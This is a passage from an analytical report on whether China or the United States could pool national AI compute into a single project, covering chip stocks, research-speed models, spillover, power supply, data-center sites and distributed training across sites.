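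Beijing could tell a Chinese company what to run on its rented chips but could not stop the chips' owner from switching them off. The American government has more direct power over these chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. Some operators that already provide such access need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The rule doesn't yet cover data centers inside the United States, and its effect will depend on enforcement.

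An analyst told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centers more than other developers do. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the gap between major releases from about six months to more than a year. A Chinese project that depended on rented chips would face the same risk, probably when the United States noticed the project.

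### The break-even share for China

The table gives China's break-even share against Epoch AI's estimate of 1.743 million H100e for OpenAI in December 2025. It assumes for now that f (the factor for serving customers) and u (the factor for efficiency) are the same in both countries. The estimates for chips in China differ only in how much smuggling they assume. The estimates that include rented compute are ChinaTalk's median and range.

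| Estimate | Chips in China (H100e) | Share to pool | With rented compute (H100e) | Share to pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.65 million | 106% | 1.8 million | 97% |
| Middle | 2.0 million | 87% | 2.8 million | 62% |
| High | 3.0 million | 58% | 4.8 million | 36% |

The 62% in the middle row depends on foreign owners continuing to supply about a million H100e. Pooling that share looks feasible for a determined state, but with only the chips inside China, it would have to pool 87% to match OpenAI. The Chinese figures also include chips awaiting installation, while OpenAI's figure covers chips in use. If more than 13% of the chips in China weren't yet running, all the working chips in the country combined would have fallen short of OpenAI's total.

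Pooling 87% would also leave only about 260,000 H100e for everything else. Corvino estimates that China needs at least 431,000 installed H100e just to run its existing AI services. His figure is probably too low, because he allows only 30,000 H100e for the recommender systems of all Chinese platforms. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta alone has several hundred thousand H100e outside its AI laboratory.

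A state project could turn customers away and so need fewer chips. Suppose OpenAI has half its compute free for research and the Chinese pool has 90% free. China would then need about 970,000 H100e, or 48% of the chips inside the country. But if mixed chips and slow links cut the pool's efficiency to 0.6, as in the earlier invented example, China would need 1.6 million, or 81%, which nearly cancels the gain from turning customers away.

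China's position has probably worsened during 2026. OpenAI's spending plan implies it will have more than 5 million H100e by the end of the year, while all Chinese developers together had access to a little over 4 million in the autumn. Matching only OpenAI's research compute, around 3 million H100e, would take roughly 70% of the Chinese total, before accounting for any loss of efficiency.

### Is China more concentrated than the United States?

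The available evidence doesn't show that Chinese compute is already more concentrated than American compute, though the argument for pooling often assumes it is. If the $105 billion for Chinese cloud providers includes ByteDance's earlier plan of $30 billion, ByteDance accounts for 29% of it. If ByteDance spends $70 billion and the others don't change their plans, its share rises to 48%. Google owns about 35% of the five American hyperscalers' compute, so ByteDance could be less or more dominant among Chinese owners than Google is among American ones. One year's spending is also only a rough guide to a company's stock of chips, which it built up over several years.

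ByteDance's AI developers don't get all of its chips, because the company also runs the recommender systems behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta each give their AI laboratories about half of their running chips. If ByteDance does the same, and if its share of China's compute matches its share of spending, its AI project would have had 14 to 24% of China's compute at the end of 2025, or 400,000 to 670,000 H100e. The top of that range is about equal to SpaceXAI's compute. OpenAI had 15 to 19% of American compute.

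The new American rental rule could concentrate China's AI compute in fewer companies without any order from Beijing. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have stockpiles and profitable businesses to sustain them, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are unprofitable and, according to Hindustan Times, must keep releasing new models to raise money. If the smaller laboratories fail or sell to the large companies, the largest Chinese project would gain researchers and perhaps some chips, while the compute available to China as a whole shrank.

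## What a project gains from more compute

A project can use extra compute for a larger training run, which directly produces a more capable model. It can also use the compute for research, which improves the methods for training every later model. The same chips can't do both at once, and the two uses have quite different returns.

### One larger training run

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a project that gets five times its previous compute can train the next size of model 12 to 14 months early. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that putting all US AI compute under one organization would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5 and bring scaling forward by about a year. Merging the five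 leading American developers at the end of 2025 would have given the merged project 3.5 times OpenAI's compute and brought scaling forward by 9 to 11 months.

The capability gained from a year of scaling is harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that it rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, five times the compute would add about 10 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The gain from compute alone may be smaller, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and use better methods.

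If the merged project and its rivals all grow their compute at the same rate, the merged project stays about a year ahead. Its lead would be longer if growth slowed, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts because larger data centers take longer to build. If compute only doubled every year, a rival would need 2.3 years to make up a fivefold gap.

The merged project might not be able to use all its compute immediately. Berg and Ho point out that a big jump in scale requires smaller test runs first, and suggest this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A company can also get some of the benefit without merging by postponing experiments to train a larger model, since final training runs take a minority of the research budget.

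### Research speed and the exponent λ

Economists often describe the speed of research with an equation from growth theory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances. The exponent λ describes how much the speed of improvement increases with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, because people or AI systems working in parallel partly repeat each other's work.

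*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which makes research effort proportional to compute. Under this assumption, if five equal projects merge, the merged project does research 5^λ times as fast as each of the five did. That is 2.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5, which cuts a year's research to about five and a half months, and 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.25, which cuts it to eight months.

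The earlier estimates imply that if China had pooled all the compute its firms could use at the end of 2025, one project would have had 4 to 7 times ByteDance's share. Research would have gone 2.0 to 2.6 times as fast at a λ of 0.5, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast at 0.25.

A low λ weakens the case for pooling, but it also means that a shortage of chips slows a project less. A project with half its rival's compute works at 71% of the rival's speed if λ is 0.5 and at 84% if λ is 0.25.

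These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured λ for AI research. Tadepalli explains that historical data can't separate λ from β. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, researchers can estimate only the ratio of the two exponents from the data. A ratio of 1.07, for example, could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.93, or that λ is 0.25 and β is 0.23. Both pairs fit the same history, but merging five projects speeds up research 5-fold under the first pair and 1.5-fold under the second.

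λ also probably falls as a project grows. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes an exponent of 0.7 when a company expands from 800 to 4,000 employees, and 0.3 when it expands from 4,000 to 200,000. The fivefold expansion triples research speed, and it takes a further fiftyfold expansion to triple it again. These exponents are assumptions too, but it would be surprising if the thousandth researcher on a problem added as much as the tenth.

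### What rival firms already learn from each other

The calculation so far leaves out what the five firms learn from each other. This spread of results between rivals, called spillover, reduces what a merger can add.

A simple way to include it is to let k be the fraction of each rival's research that reaches a firm in time to be useful and that the firm hasn't already done itself. Each of n equal firms then progresses as if it had 1 + k(n − 1) times its own compute. A merged project has n times as much, so the gain in speed is:

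(n / (1 + k(n − 1)))^λ

| λ | No spillover (k = 0) | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 3.1 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 5 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |

Duplication between firms is one reason k is below 1. If all five firms run the same failed experiment, four of them waste the compute they used on it, and a merged project could run it once. But at a λ of 0.5, even modest spillover of a quarter reduces the gain from a merger from 2.2 times to 1.6 times.

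There is hardly any evidence about the size of k. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. This suggests that a follower can learn a lot from a leader, even across a border, but DeepSeek's own research may also explain much of its progress.

Spillover also changes the break-even share. In the invented example, country B had to pool 80% of its chips to equal one of country A's five firms. If k is 0.25 among A's firms but no results reach B, each firm does research as if it had twice its compute, and B would need 160% of its chips to match one of them. If B instead learns as much from each of A's firms as they learn from one another, it needs only 60%, because it learns from five firms while each of them learns from four.

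### Can research labour replace compute?

A project short of chips might compensate with more or better researchers. How far it can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how much the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a research group can replace much of one with the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one eventually limits the group's output however much it has of the other.

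In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

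Their other version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The two estimates differ because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when inputs are substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as if they had no good alternative.

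The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the experiment-based estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate isn't very secure either. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

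In the experiment-based version, the number of near-frontier experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute of the largest training run. If a merged project uses its fivefold compute to train models five times as large, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than each firm could before. To run five times as many, it has to keep its models at the old size. Whatever the exact value of σ, a merged project can therefore get either the year of scaling or the full increase in research speed, or part of each.

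### When compute supplies the researchers

Before automation, extra chips alone speed up a project's research less than extra chips and staff together. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending indicates how strongly research effort responds to that input. Compute was about two fifths of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. If a government gave one firm the chips of four equal rivals but none of their researchers, a λ of 0.5 would imply research only about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 2.2 times if the firm also got the researchers.

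Tadepalli's model can be used to estimate how much more a project benefits from extra chips alone once its chips also run AI researchers. It divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can, and treats them as complements with a σ of 0.61. Suppose a project's chips supply ten times as much research labour as its human staff. If AI can do half the tasks, five times the compute raises research effort by only 22%, because the humans can't keep up. If AI can do 90% of them, the same increase in compute raises effort 3.8-fold. With a λ of 0.5, research would be 1.1 times as fast in the first case and 1.9 times as fast in the second. Returns to concentration should therefore rise steeply as automation nears completion, even if λ stays the same.

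There are signs that projects have begun to use compute as a source of labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, although they think that share is probably still small compared with staff and experiments.

Another argument for rising returns is that cheap AI labour makes experiment compute the scarce input. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. In the note's illustrative model, σ is about 0.83. If labour and compute have equal weight in that model, unlimited labour can increase research effort at most 32-fold while compute stays fixed. The limit is proportional to compute, so a project with five times the chips has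 a limit five times as high. The bottleneck therefore makes concentrated compute more valuable, even though it makes an explosion less likely.

Better researchers might find ways around the limit. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers thought that a project with abundant AI labour could learn considerably more from the same compute by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failed runs early. But in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) summarises his University of Chicago team's finding as roughly that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that's right, a small project can't fully replace missing chips with clever experiments.

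More efficient algorithms would also let a project run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply that this doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because the same efficiency gains raise the scale of the frontier. Their argument is convincing only if a project always expands its largest model as far as its compute allows. During a takeoff, a project could hold the size steady for a few months.

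Large projects might also benefit more from each algorithmic discovery. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped models trained with a lot of compute. In the most extreme version they consider, better algorithms do nothing until training compute grows to match them. A project with excellent algorithms and few chips would then gain little from its own research. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found improvements that depend on more compute because they expected compute to keep growing. Researchers who expected a fixed supply of chips might look for other improvements.

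Secrecy might also raise returns. A firm with a model that speeds up research has a strong reason to keep it internal, where rivals can't see it and imitate it. Staff moves would also spread fewer ideas. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) notes that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't be tempted to leave and found competitors. With λ at 0.5, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.1 in the spillover formula raises the gain from merging five firms from 1.3 times to 1.9 times. But the firms would still want to sell their best models, and competitors can study every model they release.

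### Limits on parallel work

The case against rising returns is that a fivefold increase in AI researchers may add few new ideas, because copies of one model tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Five firms with five different models have at least some diversity, which a merged project would lose if it standardised on one model. But he also expects developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, since they can train each copy differently. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate, because they can share code and experiment logs and don't need years of education.

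Trammell's main objection is to the usual assumption that λ is constant however large a project becomes. He argues that with today's tools, only so many researchers can work productively at once, and any more add nothing. If each of the five firms had already reached that limit, merging them would speed up research only by letting all of them use the best firm's tools. Raising the limit is itself a research problem. If the tools for coordination improve as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion might still happen but would take longer, or research might speed up once without continuing to accelerate. Trammell thinks automation will probably still produce an explosion, but says this parameter has barely been studied.

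Cunningham and Shetty (2026) describe a related limit in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing an AI agent to a robot that can pick only low-hanging fruit. Adding robots clears the lower branches sooner, but none of them can reach the higher fruit. Pooled compute could still help if the project used some of it to train a better model that can solve harder problems.

More chips let a project run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten work that has to happen in sequence. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a project often can't design its next experiment until it knows how the last one turned out. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed expected experiment time to limit progress even with abundant labour, and guessed that overall progress might then be 2 to 20 times faster. More efficient algorithms and faster chips could shorten each step,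 but those improvements come from research, so a merged project has to get through some of the slow steps first.

A merger may also reduce the number of approaches that researchers try. Suppose five firms each back a different idea, and each idea has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A merged project that backs only one idea has a 20% chance, unless the extra compute improves the odds. If it funds all five, it has a 67% chance, which is higher than any of the separate firms had. So the loss depends on whether the project's leaders tolerate internal competition. The risk that a merged project becomes more bureaucratic also depends on how it is managed.

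The argument that compute will supply labour seems the most solid, because it follows from what automation means and doesn't require λ to rise. It implies that chips without their owners' staff will become much more useful. It is much less clear whether five times the total research effort will gain more than it does now, since less spillover would increase the gain but limits on parallel work would reduce it.

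### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop between better AI and faster research must be to sustain itself when compute and human staff stay fixed. They find that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working 4 times as fast with Claude. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this comes to 9% per point, and they think the reported speedup is very likely too high. The loop therefore doesn't appear self-sustaining yet, although they expect it is getting stronger.

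Even a loop below the threshold increases what a project gains from compute. At 9% per point, each improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement a little over half as large, which leads to another, so the total eventually reaches about 2.3 times the first improvement. But each round takes time, so a project wouldn't get this benefit immediately after a merger.

Tadepalli's central estimate is closer to the threshold. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs only a little more than 2 to accelerate. His simulations produce an explosion in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability. His model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not a possible shortage of compute for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. Davidson and Houlden are more confident. In *How quick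 and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they give about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

If the loop does sustain itself, λ also determines how much time a larger project saves. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows that a project with a fifth of an automated workforce takes 5^λ times as long to reach the point where growth becomes infinite in the paper's model. An explosion that would take one firm two years would take the merged project about 11 months if λ is 0.5, or 16 months if it is 0.25. This assumes that λ stays constant, which Trammell doubts.

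Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise, but two proposals could produce better evidence. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much further the larger groups get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answer for doubling both would be a direct estimate of 2^λ.

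## Power, sites and networks as limits on one project

When several organizations pool their chips, the chips stay in the data centers where their owners installed them, often more than a thousand kilometres apart. A project that trains one model on all of them would need either fast links between the sites or, if it moved the chips to one site, a very large supply of electricity there.

Electricity limits how fast a project can add new chips and how many it can put in one place. It doesn't prevent a project from taking over chips that are already running, because those already have power.

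### The largest campuses

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers using satellite images and permits. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the capacity available to computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW. The table lists the three running sites with the most compute, Meta's next large site, and two of the largest sites in China, as of November 2026.

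| Site and users | Land clearing | First part running | IT power | H100e | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor) | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW and 1.8 million H100e in early 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Complete |
| Project Rainier, Indiana (Anthropic) | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW and 1.7 million H100e in early 2028 |
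| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Dec 2024 | Early 2028 (projected) | 0 | 0 | 1,632 MW and 4.1 million H100e in early 2028 |
| VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (possibly ByteDance) | Mar 2024 | Jul 2025 | 221 MW | 123,000 | 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in late 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Oct 2023 | Jun 2025 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will have the most power of any site it tracks, with 2,263 MW in 2028.

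The largest site has only a small part of its country's stock. The American stock was roughly 9 to 12 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it has grown 2.5-fold since, Colossus 2 has 5 to 7% of it. The estimates for autumn 2026 imply about 3 million H100e inside China, of which the VNET campus has about 4%. Colossus 2 has 12 times as much compute as the VNET campus, so a Chinese project would have to combine a dozen sites of that size to match it.

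A site's total can also overstate the compute one project has there, as at Colossus 2, which three companies use. The largest projects already depend on many sites. OpenAI's spending plan implies more than 5 million H100e by the end of 2026, and Abilene supplies about a fifth of that. Some of the difficulty of working across sites therefore affects both countries' projects and cancels out when they are compared.

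### Grid connections

A gigawatt for one data center is small compared with the United States' generating capacity of about 1,200 GW, but it is a very large local load, about as much as the biggest aluminium smelters use. According to Epoch AI's study of the limits on AI training up to 2030, which relies mostly on 2024 data, new American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection. New transmission lines typically took about ten years.

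A developer can avoid some of this delay by choosing a site where the grid has spare capacity, or by planning the power supply along with the buildings. Meta says it has worked with the utility Entergy since the early planning of Hyperion, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects that the equipment for a 1.8 GW load will be in service in December 2026, a year before the data center opens. The grid connection therefore doesn't seem to be holding up the project.

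Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that companies plan gigawatt sites in states such as Texas because they have plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation. The August 2026 pause on data-center approvals in Texas shows that lighter regulation can disappear quickly. A pause presumably hurts companies that have not yet secured a site the most, so it could help the largest existing projects keep their lead.

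### On-site power

Companies that can't wait for the grid build their own power plants. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals of 2025 were multi-gigawatt campuses planned to run entirely off the grid. SpaceXAI powers Colossus 2 with natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

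The Abilene site gets its power from both gas and the grid. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found from satellite images that the site's developer took 13 months to build 360 MW of gas turbines. In *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, Cleanview reports that the developers of OpenAI's Stargate sites are building a total of 6.8 GW of their own generating capacity.

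Cost is rarely the obstacle to powering a large AI project. Epoch AI's study of training limits estimated that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that a kilowatt can power cost about $17,000. A developer could pay double for a power plant to get it sooner, and the extra cost would be only about 5% of the cost of the chips.

### Transformers and construction time

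A site also needs transformers, which lower the voltage from transmission lines to a level its equipment can use. Delivery took up to two years in 2024. New orders now take three to four years, compared with six to eight months historically, according to CUDO Compute's *Building for 70% AI-driven demand*. CUDO Compute sells computing capacity, so it is not a neutral source, and delays that long don't affect every project. Abilene, for example, went from bare land to 824 MW in 29 months, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

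The median American site takes two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026). Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in under 16 months, helped by an existing building. Project Rainier took 32 months to pass 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Because construction takes this long, most of the sites a project can use in the next year or two are already being built, whatever a government decides today.

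China seems to be limited more by chips than by electricity. IT power divided by computing power is about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e at Abilene, but 1.8 at the VNET campus and 2.1 at Horinger, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Even at 2 kilowatts each, the roughly 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 would need only about 4 GW.

DeepSeek's plans also suggest that chips are the tighter limit. It wants a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and its related data imply that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100e, so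 an order of 160,000 would add only about 80,000 H100e.

### A single American project

Berg and Ho's July 2025 study of an "AI Manhattan Project" gives the most direct estimate of how large one American project could become. In their scenario, the government starts a project, consolidates private compute under it, and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at their peaks. Those peaks were 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today.

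In the first of two estimates of the project's compute, they multiplied three years of Apollo-level spending by the computing power that a dollar buys. They assumed that 80% of the money goes to hardware and that chips deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year. A 100-day training run on those chips, at 40% of peak speed, would use 1.2e29 operations (12 followed by 28 zeros).

In the second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and multiplied the result by the American share of the world's AI compute. This gave 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, enough for a training run of around 3e29 operations. Their headline figure is 2e29, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model at the time. Without a national project, the trend in training compute would reach that scale about two years later.

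Some of their assumptions now look cautious. If the American stock did grow 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach 27 million H100e around the end of that year rather than in late 2027. But a run of that scale would use nearly every AI chip in the country for more than three months, leaving almost none to serve customers. In the formula for usable compute, s and f would both be close to 1.

The estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5 holds even if the government can't speed up the power supply at all. It is more reliable than the estimate for the 2e29 run because it doesn't depend on new power plants or hundreds of billions of dollars of new chips.

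### Would 7.4 gigawatts be enough?

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, or about 270 watts each. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 GW of power for about 1.7 million H100e, or about 1,100 watts each. At that rate, 27 million H100e would need about 30 GW, half of France's generating capacity.

Their notes explain most of the fourfold difference. They start with a server that holds eight H100s and uses 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding 10% for cooling and other overheads brings this to 1,400 watts. Multiplying by a utilization of 0.4 lowers it to 560 watts, and assuming that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year roughly halves that.

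The assumption about efficiency is reasonable. According to Epoch AI, the compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while its electrical power has doubled every ten. These rates imply that compute per watt grew by about 43% a year. Hyperion's projected figures come to only 0.4 kilowatts per H100e.

The utilization factor is harder to defend. Berg and Ho set it at 0.4, the same value they use for the fraction of peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. But a chip running at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed uses much more than 40% of its maximum power, because it also spends energy moving data. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centers at 60 to 80% of capacity, and the power supply has to cover peaks above that average.

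Their method gives 18.5 GW without the factor of 0.4. The rest of the gap to 30 GW comes from their assumption that later chips use less energy. A fleet built over several years would include many older chips, so about 20 GW is a more realistic requirement.

This weakens their argument that power would not be a bottleneck. They note that companies had newly planned 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity for 2027, enough for a 7.4 GW site but less than half of what a 20 GW site would need. A 20 GW site would also be about nine times the size of the largest one Epoch AI tracks. Emergency legal powers could move the project ahead of other customers, but the developers would still have to build the site in a year or two.

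Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case for the power supply. 20 GW looks much more manageable when spread over the whole country. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. A pooled project could use the power that each company has already arranged for its own chips, and it would avoid making one site the obvious target for an attack, but it would face the problem of making distant sites work together.

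### What the sites must exchange

A language model learns by predicting text. In each training step, it processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate how to change each of its parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce its prediction errors. These proposed changes are called the gradient. The chips then apply them and start on the next batch.

A large model is too big for one chip, so each copy is split across a group of chips. These chips exchange intermediate results many times within each training step, which requires very fast links, so engineers normally keep the group in one building. Other groups hold identical copies and process other parts of the batch. At the end of the step, all the groups average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Only this exchange has to cross between sites.

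Distance causes an unavoidable delay, because light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In its study, Epoch AI considers an 11,000 km fibre loop connecting the main American data centers. One trip around the loop takes 55 milliseconds and an averaging operation needs two trips, which adds 110 milliseconds to each step. With this delay alone, about 240 million steps would still fit in 300 days, far more than a training run is likely to need.

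Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, matters more. In the study's example, a model has 16 trillion parameters and its gradient uses 8 bits for each, or 128 terabits (trillions of bits) in total. Averaging the gradient around a ring of sites requires each site to send about twice that amount, which takes about 5 seconds at 51.2 terabits per second, the capacity of a single high-end switch in 2024. Epoch AI expects links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be achievable by 2030, which would cut the time to less than a tenth of a second.

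Whether 5 seconds is a long time depends on how long the chips spend calculating. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). With 60 million tokens in a batch, a million H100e at 40% of peak speed need about 7.3 seconds per step, and 5 million need about 1.5 seconds. The table shows the share of time the chips spend calculating if they pause during each exchange.

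| Chips in the run | One switch per link, exchange at every step | 4,000-terabit link, exchange at every step | One switch per link, exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100e | 59% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 million H100e | 23% | 89% | 97% |

So the more chips a project pools for one run, the better its links must be, unless it can use larger batches without harming the training. Software can reduce the time lost by overlapping some of the data exchange with calculation. But many large models use only part of their parameters for each token, which increases the time lost because they do less calculation for the same amount of data exchanged.

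Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to be a major constraint by 2030, because adding fibre is simple engineering and costs little compared with the chips. This is convincing for a company with several years to prepare. But a state that pools its chips in a crisis would have to begin with the links the owners had already built, and rival companies have had little reason to connect to each other's data centers.

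### Exchanging data less often

The last column of the table shows another solution. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), and several variants have followed. Each site trains its own copy of the same model independently for many steps, perhaps hundreds. The sites then calculate how far each copy has moved from the common starting point and average these changes. They apply the average to the shared model, and every site continues from the result.

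If the sites exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, they need about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Variants of this method reduce peak demand further by sending different parts of the model at different times, or by using fewer bits for each number.

However, the copies diverge between exchanges because each learns from different text, so the averaged model may learn less from the same amount of compute. Longer intervals and more sites tend to make this worse. The 97% in the table accounts only for lost time, so the total loss of efficiency could be larger.

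### How far demonstrations have gone

The large published demonstrations come with few details, and those with detailed results are much smaller. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a variant of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The company reported that the chips spent 83 to 96% of the time calculating. The model in Epoch AI's example is 1,600 times as large as INTELLECT-1.

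Google reportedly trained a much larger model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centers. This shows that a leading company can train across sites, but it's unclear how far apart they were, so the example is weak evidence about training over a national network.

China has run the most ambitious test of computing across distant sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes the Future Network Test Facility, which began operating in December 2025 and connects 40 cities across a span of 2,000 km with 55,000 km of optical fibre. The facility allegedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center.

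The 98% efficiency is plausible for a modest number of chips with a dedicated high-capacity link. Light crosses 2,000 km of fibre in about 10 milliseconds, and the table above shows a 2% loss for a million H100e with a very fast connection. But the claim comes from a vendor's blog, and it is hard to interpret without the size of the model and the number of chips at each end. It would be a mistake to assume the same efficiency for a project that joined most of China's large sites.

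### Different chips in one project

Sites also differ in their chips. An American merger would combine Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. In China, even a single campus can have a considerable mix. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts about 84,000 Nvidia H20s at Huawei's site in Wuhu, alongside roughly 89,000 Huawei chips of three types. Together they come to only 53,000 H100e.

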